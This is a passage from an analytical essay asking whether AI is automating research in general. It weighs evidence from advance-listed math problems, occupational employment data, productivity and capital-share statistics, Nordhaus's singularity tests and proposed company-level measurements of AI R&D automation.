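Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics and computing, where general automation should appear first. METR notes that peers usually judge the work of physicists, chemists and biologists on its quality, and that a single numerical measure is generally available only where results are easy to check. The available data therefore provide little evidence of whether general automation has reached the laboratory.

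The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has said a paper that seemed to fill this gap "should be withdrawn from public discourse". In the paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT reported that materials scientists with AI assistance discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovation. The discussion under *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* quotes both these figures and MIT's later notice.

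The study was persuasive because it appeared to follow AI's benefits from discovery to patents and products, which is far better than counting papers, and because the gains were large but not absurd. But all three numbers came from one study, so if its data are unsound, all three are unreliable.

MIT kept its review confidential, so outsiders can't use it to tell which parts of the paper, if any, were reliable. The withdrawal doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists, so anyone who changed their mind because of the paper should return to what they believed before. Confirmation by a second group using separate data, or an independent check of the original records, would have made the result much safer to rely on.

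### Counting progress on problems listed in advance

Problems chosen in advance measure discovery better than papers or announcements. In First Proof, eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished problems from their own research and gave AI one week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI thought an internal model had probably solved at least five, after at first saying six. OpenAI said it wanted to discuss a more rigorous design for future rounds. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the organization maintains a larger set of unsolved problems, which it expanded in July.

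Researchers in other fields could draw up similar lists. A materials list might include making a battery that keeps 90% of its capacity after a stated number of charges, and a biology list might include finding which of several proteins causes a particular effect. Experts would rate the importance of each problem before anyone tried it and state what would count as a solution. They would also need to add a new set each year, chosen in the same way. Otherwise, a field that solves its easy problems first will appear to slow down.

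The next step is to divide the number of solutions by the number of human researchers working on the problems, and separately by total spending. Suppose 500 researchers with $100 million solve 20 problems in one year, and the same number with $400 million solve 60 the next. Solutions per researcher triple, but solutions per million dollars fall from 0.20 to 0.15. AI may be doing much more of the work, but the extra money could also account for the gain. If spending had risen only to $120 million, solutions per million dollars would have risen to 0.50, and the extra money would be a much weaker explanation.

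Any measure of spending has to include failed attempts and the time people spend checking results. Costs vary enormously even within mathematics. Each result in OpenAI's October release took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average, whereas the Navier–Stokes solution took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars. Counting the two alike would miss most of the difference in cost, and probably in importance.

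A specialised tool should raise solutions per researcher in one or two fields, whereas general research automation should raise them in most of the fields on the lists within a few years, beginning where results are easy to check. The cost of technologies could be a further test for laboratory work. METR points to a database that tracks the unit costs of 66 technologies, but these series end in 2013. Updating them would show whether physical technologies are now getting cheaper faster than before modern AI.

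## Would general automation cause job losses in many occupations at once?

An AI system that could do most kinds of research could probably also do much of the work of accountants, lawyers and marketing staff, because those jobs also consist largely of reading, writing and analysis. Employment could then fall in many occupations within a few years. Specialised tools, by contrast, have tended to displace workers in one occupation at a time. For example, automatic switching put telephone operators out of work but did not affect bookkeepers.

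The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks AI is changing many sectors together within a year or two, whereas the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took roughly 80 years, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*.

A tool that covers only a small part of a job doesn't necessarily reduce employment. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that does academic economists' expense reports, which leaves them more time for other work and could make them more valuable to employers. Job losses are more likely when a technology covers most of what a worker does. General automation would do that in many occupations, so its job losses should show synchrony, meaning they occur at about the same time across those occupations, beyond what the business cycle explains.

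### Removing the business cycle and industry trends

A raw fall in employment is a poor sign of automation, because recessions cut jobs in nearly every occupation and a shrinking industry cuts jobs of every kind. An analyst can estimate both effects and subtract them:

*r* = *g* − *b*·*c* − *s*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of employment in an occupation. The state of the business cycle, *c*, could be measured by how far growth in total employment is above or below normal. The coefficient *b* is how strongly the occupation responded to past booms and recessions. The industry trend, *s*, is the trend growth of the industries where the occupation's members work, weighted by how many work in each. The remainder, *r*, is the growth that neither the cycle nor the industries explain. If automation is general, the remainders should turn negative in many occupations at about the same time, and should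 be most negative where AI can do most of the work.

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Change in employment | Business cycle | Industry trend | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bookkeepers** | High | −7% | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| **Translators** | High | −6% | −2 | +1 | −5 |
| **Laboratory analysts** | High | −1% | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| **Shop assistants** | Low | −6% | −3 | −3 | 0 |
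| **Electricians** | Low | +2% | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| **Care workers** | Low | +3% | 0 | +3 | 0 |

Translators and shop assistants both lost 6% of their jobs, but the recession and the decline of retailing explain the whole loss among shop assistants. Employment of laboratory analysts hardly fell, yet it ended 3 points lower than expected given the recession and the growth of their industry. After subtracting the effects of the recession and industry trends, the remaining change in employment averages −4 points in the exposed occupations and close to zero in the others.

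One general system is a plausible cause because all three exposed occupations fell behind in the same year. If bookkeepers had fallen behind in the first year, translators in the fourth and analysts in the eighth, three separate tools would be a better explanation.

A real test needs many more occupations. Suppose 20 exposed occupations each have an independent one-in-ten chance of an unusually bad year. The probability that 12 or more have one in the same year is less than one in ten million. Such a result would show that the job losses had a common cause, though not necessarily AI.

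Subtracting industry trends can also remove too much. If AI lets publishers manage with fewer editors, designers and clerks, employment falls throughout publishing, and an analyst will mistake AI's effect for an industry trend.

### The pattern before ChatGPT

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, later looked for signs of a new kind of automation in the job market. Scholl and Hanson reasoned that such automation should change which jobs become automated. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019; shorter version in *Economics Letters*, 2020) uses 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019.

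They found no such change. A set of 25 simple job features explained about 55% of the variation in automation throughout the period. The best predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, which is more typical of production lines than offices. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained only about 15%, and added little to the 25 features. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment.

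The average reported level of automation did not rise either, but this result is less certain. In *Automation*, a blog post about the study, Hanson concedes that the experts' standards may have drifted. If they came to expect more of a job before calling it highly automated, automation could have increased a lot without raising the levels they reported. Drifting standards would be less likely to hide a change in which jobs were the most automated.

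In May 2025, Hanson added a note to another post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, saying that Scholl had found little change after adding five more years of data. The data would then run to about 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, so the study is a good baseline. If AI is now replacing office workers, features such as working with documents should become better predictors of automation, and the speed of equipment should become a worse one.

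An article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) supports the same baseline. It followed occupations that writers on automation had named as examples, and found little support in BLS data since 1999 for a general acceleration in job losses. But *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* (Aaronson and Phelan, 2020) found that low-wage automation had accelerated since the financial crisis and spread to more kinds of jobs. It reduced employment in both routine mental and routine manual work. So losses can spread across occupations without a general AI system.

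### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

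They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

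The losses among young workers are fairly broad. Their employment rose in only about 30% of the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 60% of the least exposed, and the gap remains even excluding technology firms and computer occupations. The gap is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is level or rising where they use it mainly for help with their own work.

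Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so layoff data alone would not have shown the change.

#### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Interest rates rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and they might have reduced hiring in the occupations exposed to AI. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that exposed jobs are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. When they adjust for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed groups is about 18 points, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.

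The early start of the decline is harder to attribute to AI. Few employers could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within months of its release. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each firm's overall hiring, the decline became noticeable only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall faster in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have caused the change.

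Companies had also hired too many people during the boom after the pandemic. *Where Are the Jobs?* (Richter, 2026) describes how US professional and business services expanded in 2021 and 2022, then shed the excess jobs and didn't reach a low point until October 2025. This could explain several years of weak hiring. But by November 2022, exposed occupations had already returned to roughly where they stood relative to other occupations before the pandemic, so the later decline took young workers below that level.

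Education is the most serious difficulty. Allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap to about 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work brings it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or they may be struggling because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If AI is the reason, allowing for education removes part of its real effect.

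Comparing graduates with each other avoids some of this ambiguity. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that new graduates in the most exposed subjects initially had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Some had moved to lower-paying sectors. A weaker market for degrees in general would not easily explain this, though demand for particular subjects can fall for many reasons.

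The size of the gap is also uncertain, since it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that estimates accounting for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. AI probably caused some of the decline, especially since 2024, but the data can't show how much.

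### Studies that find little change

Yale's Budget Lab looked for disruption across the whole labour market by tracking the occupational mix, which is each occupation's share of all workers. If clerks fall from 5% of workers to 4% and nurses rise from 3% to 4%, the mix has shifted by one point. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*, the mix was changing about as it did when personal computers and the internet arrived, and people from occupations exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer.

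This does not contradict the ADP findings. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even a 19% shortfall among those young, exposed workers is only about 1% of all jobs, which could easily go undetected in a measure of the whole market.

The Danish evidence is more of a challenge. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after the chatbots arrived. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%.

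Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. If AI were replacing junior staff, we would expect the decline to be largest where employers had adopted it. AI could still have reduced employment at workplaces that don't use it, if firms stopped hiring in anticipation of AI or lost business to competitors that use it. But the Danish result makes AI a less likely cause of the decline up to 2024.

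The study is much weaker evidence about 2026. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average time saved at 3%. A saving that small gives no reason to expect large job losses, and AI agents have since become able to do much longer tasks.

#### Official figures and announced layoffs

In November 2024 BLS listed 18 occupations in which it thought AI could reasonably affect employment. Boesler reports in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* that employment in these occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew 0.8%. Customer service lost about 130,000 jobs, or 4.8%. BLS drew up the list before these figures existed, so it couldn't have chosen the occupations to fit them.

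The 17 occupations other than medical secretaries shrank by 1.6% for the second year running. The number of medical secretaries is growing along with health care, and the test should remove industry trends like this. But a fair version would adjust all 18 occupations for their industries instead of dropping one that grew.

Pew Research Center's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) found that across 480 US occupations, men's employment grew by 6.3% more for each additional point on a 3.5-point scale of AI exposure, while women's growth hardly varied with exposure. These figures don't rule out job losses since 2022, because Pew compared 2017–19 with 2023–26, and the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 fell in between. An occupation could have grown a lot by 2022, shrunk since, and still count as growing.

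Unemployment figures also conflict with the idea of mass displacement. The Brookings review cites research by Eckhardt and Goldschlag in which unemployment rose less among people in more exposed occupations. But people can keep their jobs and still find it harder to get new ones. Ahn and Carollo (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that rates of finding jobs and switching employers have fallen more for highly exposed workers than for others.

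Announced layoffs are weaker evidence because they depend on the reasons employers choose to give. Employers blamed AI for about 4.5% of announced US job cuts in 2025, according to Clubic, and for about 21% (120,136 planned cuts) from January to September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. In an OECD survey described in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*, employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them.

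Goldman Sachs estimates that, across the US job market, AI removes about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing work and adds about 9,000 by assisting workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026) reports that the net loss of 16,000 a month raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point over a year. If these estimates are right, AI has reduced employment, but so far by much less than general automation of office work would.

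### Are employers hiring fewer researchers?

Job losses in customer service show little about whether AI can do research. If AI companies, universities and industrial laboratories hired fewer researchers while their research output grew, that would be more direct evidence.

The leading AI companies hired rapidly between 2023 and 2025 while their models improved. Some large technology companies have since made big cuts. In May 2026 Meta began laying off 8,000 people, not only researchers, as it moved money into AI. Greg Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told CBS News that such cuts reduce labour costs while AI investment grows, but he was not sure that AI was replacing the people who left.

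Programmers are the closest group with good data, since much of AI R&D is programming. Diario de León's *El empleo juvenil cae un 16% en las profesiones más expuestas* describes a study in which employment of US programmers has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. The slowdown remained after the researchers allowed for weaker growth in the industries that hire programmers, as the test requires. In France, employment of people aged 15 to 29 in the computing sector fell by 7.4% in the year to the end of 2025, while the value of the sector's output kept growing. Falling employment with growing output is the pattern to look for among researchers, but the French employment figure covers only young workers, many of whom do no research.

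It is harder to tell whether AI is replacing researchers at universities and industrial laboratories, because their hiring depends on grants, student numbers and company budgets. A university that loses a fifth of its grants will hire fewer researchers whatever AI can do. General employment statistics are too coarse to show the effect of AI on researchers. The US category that contains scientific and technical services has 22.5 million jobs and also covers administrative support and waste management. The Danish survey included teachers and software developers but not researchers. Universities and laboratories could help by publishing researcher headcount alongside research spending and output.

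Even accurate headcounts of researchers might give little warning of job losses. Suppose AI does 80% of each project instantly and researchers do the rest. Each researcher can then finish five times as many projects, so a company with plenty of worthwhile projects will want to hire more researchers. Once AI can do the last 20% as well, that reason to hire disappears. The number of researchers could therefore keep rising until shortly before AI replaces them. Junior hiring might fall sooner, as it has in other jobs exposed to AI.

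### Why job losses could mislead

General automation might arrive without the predicted job losses, because lower prices can increase demand. Suppose AI doubles output per worker and the price falls by half. Sales are then multiplied by 2^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Since each worker produces twice as much, employment is multiplied by 2^(ε−1). If ε is 0.5, employment falls by 29%, but if ε is 1.5, it grows by 41%. Equally automated occupations could therefore differ in whether they gain or lose jobs.

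Firms may also adjust slowly. In Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs* (2026), Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School estimates that AI could already do or assist with 41% of work tasks, but says only about a third of firms' experiments with it succeed. Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish employers were giving workers new tasks, such as checking AI's output, while pay and hours stayed the same. The economist Doug Elmendorf warns in the same Harvard Gazette article that AI's effects on jobs so far predict very little about its effects in five or ten years.

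AI research might also be automated long before other work, as the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). Paleka thinks AI companies concentrate on automating their own research because it speeds up everything else they do. They therefore automate it steadily, while teachers and novelists notice little until the companies turn to their work and automate it more abruptly. For a year or two, public models might be much worse at other jobs than they could be.

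If Paleka is right, the absence of widespread job losses is weak evidence against automation of AI R&D, and job losses elsewhere would come late but close together. So far the order has been less clear, since customer service was already losing jobs while AI companies were still hiring. But customer service may be easier to automate. Many office jobs consist largely of answering routine questions and filling in forms, so a chatbot that handled only those tasks could reduce employment in many occupations at once without being able to do research.

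A recession can also cause job losses in many occupations at once. US unemployment rose by half a percentage point between June and November 2025, to 4.6%, and The Spokesman-Review's *Americans facing a tough job market in 2025 won’t get a break* (2025) describes a hiring freeze across white-collar occupations in those months. Adjusting for the business cycle only partly solves this problem. Firms often automate during downturns to save money, and Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace more workers if the economy weakens, so an analyst who removed the whole effect of a downturn would also remove job losses caused by AI.

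US unemployment had fallen back to about 4.1% by September 2026, while the gap for young workers in exposed jobs kept widening until at least June. A general downturn is therefore unlikely to explain the most recent part of that gap, although weak hiring of graduates could still explain some of it.

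## Would it show in productivity, growth and capital's share of income?

Unlike employment figures for particular occupations, national accounts cover everything an economy produces. General research automation should eventually show up in them as faster growth in output, driven by new products and cheaper methods, and probably as a larger share of income going to the owners of computers and other capital.

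The economist William Nordhaus devised the fullest set of tests for such changes in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; journal version 2021). He defined a singularity as a time when economic growth passes 20% a year.

### Two routes to a singularity

Cheap computing won't necessarily speed up the whole economy, because people still need physical goods such as food, and most production needs labour, energy and materials. In Nordhaus's analysis, the outcome depends on how much consumers or producers replace other goods and inputs with information as it gets cheaper.

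On the demand side, suppose that consumers buy information and handicrafts. Spending on information relative to handicrafts grows by about (σ − 1)·*d* a year, where *d* is how much faster productivity grows in information than in handicrafts, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution. If *d* is 10 points and σ is 1.25, relative spending on information rises by 2.5% a year, and the economy's growth rate rises towards that of the information sector. If σ is 0.75, relative spending on information falls by 2.5% a year, so handicrafts take a growing share of spending and the economy's growth rate falls towards that of the handicraft sector. Economists call this case Baumol's cost disease.

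On the supply side, companies combine labour with information capital such as computers and software. Output grows at the rate

*g* = α·(*a* + *k*) + (1 − α)·*n*

where α is capital's share of income, *a* is the yearly improvement in the quality of capital, *k* is the growth in its quantity and *n* is the growth in labour. Suppose labour is constant, quality improves by 10% a year and quantity grows by 5%. Output then grows by 4.5% a year if α is 0.3, and by 12% if α is 0.8. When σ is above 1, companies keep switching to the improving capital, so α climbs towards 1. Part of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises *k* as well, and growth has no upper limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, with σ at 1.25, it goes off the chart after about 70 years.

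*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, points out that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation. The model describes capital taking over production, while general research automation would raise the 10% itself. Productivity growth is therefore the most relevant of Nordhaus's tests here. Capital's share of income could rise because companies automate their call centres, even if people still do all the research.

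### The seven tests

Nordhaus applied one test to the demand side and six to the supply side, using US data up to about 2013.

| Test | Prediction if a singularity is near | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer spending** | Goods whose prices fall fastest take a growing share. | Their share fell slightly, which slowed growth by at most 0.1 points a year. | Negative |
| **Productivity** | Growth speeds up. | Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline. | Negative |
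| **Capital's share of income** | It rises towards 100%. | It had risen by about half a point a year since 2000. | Positive |
| **Prices of capital goods** | They fall ever faster relative to wages. | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000. | Negative |
| **Capital relative to output** | It rises rapidly. | It fell slowly. | Negative |
| **Information's share of capital** | It rises towards 100%. | Software went from 0.7% to 1.6% between 1990 and 2012, but computers lost ground. | Positive |
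| **Wages** | Growth speeds up. | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000. | Negative |

Nordhaus extended the two positive trends and found that both would take until about 2100 or later to reach the level at which his simulation takes off. He tentatively concluded that "the Singularity is not near" and suggested that others repeat the tests as new data arrived.

The dates are the weakest part of the analysis. Computers made up 0.5% of private capital in 2012. That share would reach 80% in about 170 years if it grew by 3% a year, but in 19 years if it grew by 30% a year. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity but still saw a meaningful chance of one.

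Nordhaus also considered whether official figures miss much of what digital technology produces. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and any gains they made should appear in the output of their own industries. Consumers' purchases came to about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. If statisticians missed 10 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in those purchases, which Nordhaus thought an upper bound, measured national growth would be 0.25 percentage points too low, an error too small to hide a singularity. (The working paper gives 0.025, apparently a slip.)

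### Do the 2026 figures change any verdict?

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but the same as the average since 1947.

Output per hour can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity accounts for this by dividing output by labour and capital combined. The table shows yearly growth in both measures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

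| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2025 alone | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Both measures grew faster between 2000 and 2007 than they have since 2019. Nobody thinks AI was replacing researchers in 2005, so a return to 2.7% growth would be no reason to think it is doing so now. Some of the recent improvement is also a recovery from 2022, when companies' rapid hiring lowered output per hour (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (The Business Times, January 2026) reported economists' view that US trade and immigration policies had reduced both the demand for workers and their supply.

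British figures look similar. News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026) puts output per hour 8.8% above its 2019 average. That is growth of about 1.2% a year, slightly below the 1997 to 2024 average of 1.3%. Under the previous method, that long-run average was 1.1%, so a change of method can change measured growth as much as a modest early effect of AI would.

Capital's share of income has moved furthest in the direction Nordhaus's model predicts. In the third quarter of 2026, US workers received 53.0% of business output, the lowest share since records began in 1947, leaving a remainder of 47.0%. If the remainder grows by 0.47 points a year, the trend Nordhaus used, it will reach 80% in about 70 years. Fortune (2026) gave the workers' share as 53.8% a year earlier. If that share kept falling by 0.8 points a year, the remainder would reach 80% in the late 2060s.

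That faster rate is uncertain because the government revised its figures in between. GDN Online reported a first estimate of 52.9% for the workers' share in the second quarter of 2026. The record low is now 53.0%, so the revision must have raised that estimate. GDN Online also notes that the workers' share has been falling for decades, partly because of weaker trade unions and globalisation.

The other series show no sign of a singularity, and none of Nordhaus's verdicts changes. After inflation, hourly pay rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter. Output per unit of capital has grown by 0.1% a year since 2019, so capital is not growing faster than output. Information-processing equipment added less to the growth of capital in 2024 than in 2023 or 2022. The recent boom in computer purchases will probably reverse that, but the test based on information's share of capital was already one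 of the two that came out positive.

### Why an investment boom raises output first

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the faster growth mainly to investment and government spending. Growth was the fastest in three years, and business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate.

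Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its computers ever do anything useful. If a company spends $10 billion on one, including $6 billion on imported chips, the $10 billion counts as investment and the $6 billion is subtracted as imports, so GDP is $4 billion higher that year. Building an identical data centre the next year adds nothing to growth, because it only keeps output at the same level, so this spending raises growth only while it keeps increasing.

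Analysts quoted in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US GDP growth. This figure is misleading as a measure of AI's effect, because subtracting imports only cancels what the same equipment added to investment or inventories.

Growth figures also depend on how statisticians estimate prices. The first estimate of US third-quarter growth was 3.4%, and The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that much of the revision came from new figures for software prices. If statisticians lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more software, so measured growth rises although nobody produced anything extra.

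Total factor productivity partly avoids the problem because it counts new equipment as an input. But it can err in the other direction when companies install computers they haven't yet learned to use, because inputs rise before output does and measured productivity falls.

### Christiano's doubling criterion

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes this definition in its search for historical precedents. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes 23 years to double.

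Christiano expected AI's effects to show in economic data, because he thought less powerful systems would transform much of the economy before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky, by contrast, has argued that growth could still be about 5% a year when a superintelligence takes over.

The criterion distinguishes gradual from sudden acceleration, but it doesn't show whether AI or people using better tools caused it. AI systems that did all research could cause either pattern, depending on how quickly companies used the results. In principle, a long run of human inventions could also double world output in four years, although no tool has come close to doing so yet.

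A sudden jump in output also doesn't mean that AI itself improved suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.05% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 2%. Total output grows by about 2% in the first year, 6% in the second and 43% in the third, then almost quadruples in the fourth. At the end of the third year, output is still only about 1.6 times its level four years earlier. It therefore doubles within a single year without first doubling over four years, even though the AI part grows at the same rate throughout. Someone watching only GDP would have very little warning.

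### Why the statistics respond late

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Factories gained little when their owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electricity. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm.

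This seems right about most of the economy, but it applies less to AI companies. Their researchers build the tools they use, don't need a regulator's permission to try them, and can often check the results by computer. Paleka similarly argues that these companies automate their own work first. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with national productivity growth of 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that faster progress in methods is still only the first stage, and that some systems have to learn slowly from real-world use, as self-driving cars did. On either view, national statistics should have changed little by 2026, so we can learn little about which is right from the lack of change.

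Research is also a small part of the economy. If researchers' pay were 2% of national income and AI replaced all of them at no cost, the workers' share would fall by 2 percentage points, less than three years of decline at the recent pace. The official figures for research would barely reflect the change either, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics bases them on what companies spend. A laboratory that makes twice as many discoveries for the same money appears to have done the same amount of research. Its discoveries affect the statistics only later, when they make other products better or cheaper.

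Even a real rise in productivity growth takes years to detect. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), US total factor productivity grew by 3.9% in 2021, fell by 1.1% in 2022, and grew by 1.6%, 1.5% and 0.8% in the next three years. With swings that large, it would take about 13 years to tell a lasting rise of one percentage point from chance. The pandemic made those years unusually erratic, but even with swings half as large, it would take about three years. Detailed figures on types of capital are also slow to appear, and those for 2024 were not published until March 2026.

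### What flat statistics rule out

If AI had raised output by half in jobs that produce a tenth of GDP, with no extra hours worked, national productivity would have grown by about 5 points more than usual. It grew by 2.1% in the latest year, so we can rule out an effect that large. General automation has not yet spread through much of the economy, and any effect AI has had on research has not yet made production dramatically more efficient.

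The same figures are consistent with AI doing a large part of the research at a few companies now, or most of it soon. They also don't make a sudden rise in growth unlikely, since output would look much the same until shortly before the rise. Sustained growth of 10% or 20% a year in a rich country would be strong evidence that AI was doing more than amplifying human work, because tools have never produced such growth. But more direct measurements of research should have settled the question by then.

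## What should be measured, and who could check it?

AI companies already hold most of the records that could distinguish general research automation from human progress amplified by tools, such as how many researchers they employ, what those researchers work on and which computing jobs they run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could calculate from such records, staff surveys or experiments.

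They count any use of AI for research tasks as automation, even when a person only asks it for hypotheses. A metric that rises with AI use will therefore rise whether AI is driving the acceleration or is a tool amplifying human progress. The table gives more specific predictions for the five most relevant metrics.

| Metric | How to calculate it | Tool-amplified progress | General research automation | How a company could distort it |
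|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher headcount** | Count research staff by team and seniority, leaving out product, sales and legal staff. | Headcount grows along with output. | Output grows while headcount stays level or falls. | Reclassify researchers as product staff, or use contractors. |
| **Researchers' time** | Software classifies the activity on each researcher's screen. Report the typical share of time per activity. | People write less code but still design experiments and interpret results. | Time spent on design and interpretation shrinks too. | Count instructing an AI as "experiment design". |
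| **Distribution of computing power** | Divide all computing operations among training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers. | Internal agents' use rises, then levels off relative to customers' use. | Internal agents' use keeps rising relative to customers' use. | Label agents' work as experiments. |
| **Capital's share of research spending** | Divide computing costs for research by all research spending, and multiply by 100. | The share stays level if staff and computing grow together. | The share rises as AI replaces paid labour. | Move shared computing costs between research and products. |
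| **Human–AI trials** | Give the same tasks to people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. | People with AI do best. | AI alone does as well as people with AI. | Pick tasks that suit the preferred winner, or recruit weak participants. |

Figures for computing power are easy to misread when a company is growing. Suppose computing for internal agents rises from 10 units to 40 while computing for customers rises from 100 to 400. Both have quadrupled, so the ratio of internal to customer use is still 0.1. If customer use had risen only to 160, the ratio would have reached 0.25. That would suggest that AI was taking on more of the research, but it could also mean that customers had left for a competitor.

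Capital's share can rise without any automation. A company that spends $600 million on computing for research and $400 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. One extra training run costing $1 billion raises the share to 80%, even though the researchers work as before. Chan and colleagues suggest combining this metric with the distribution of computing power, which would show whether the money went to training runs or to agents.

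They also suggest recording how much researchers differ in performance, because powerful AI could widen the gap between people who use it well and people who don't. A wider gap would be evidence of large gains, but it would favor the explanation that AI is a tool amplifying human work, because the user's skill should matter less if AI were doing the research.

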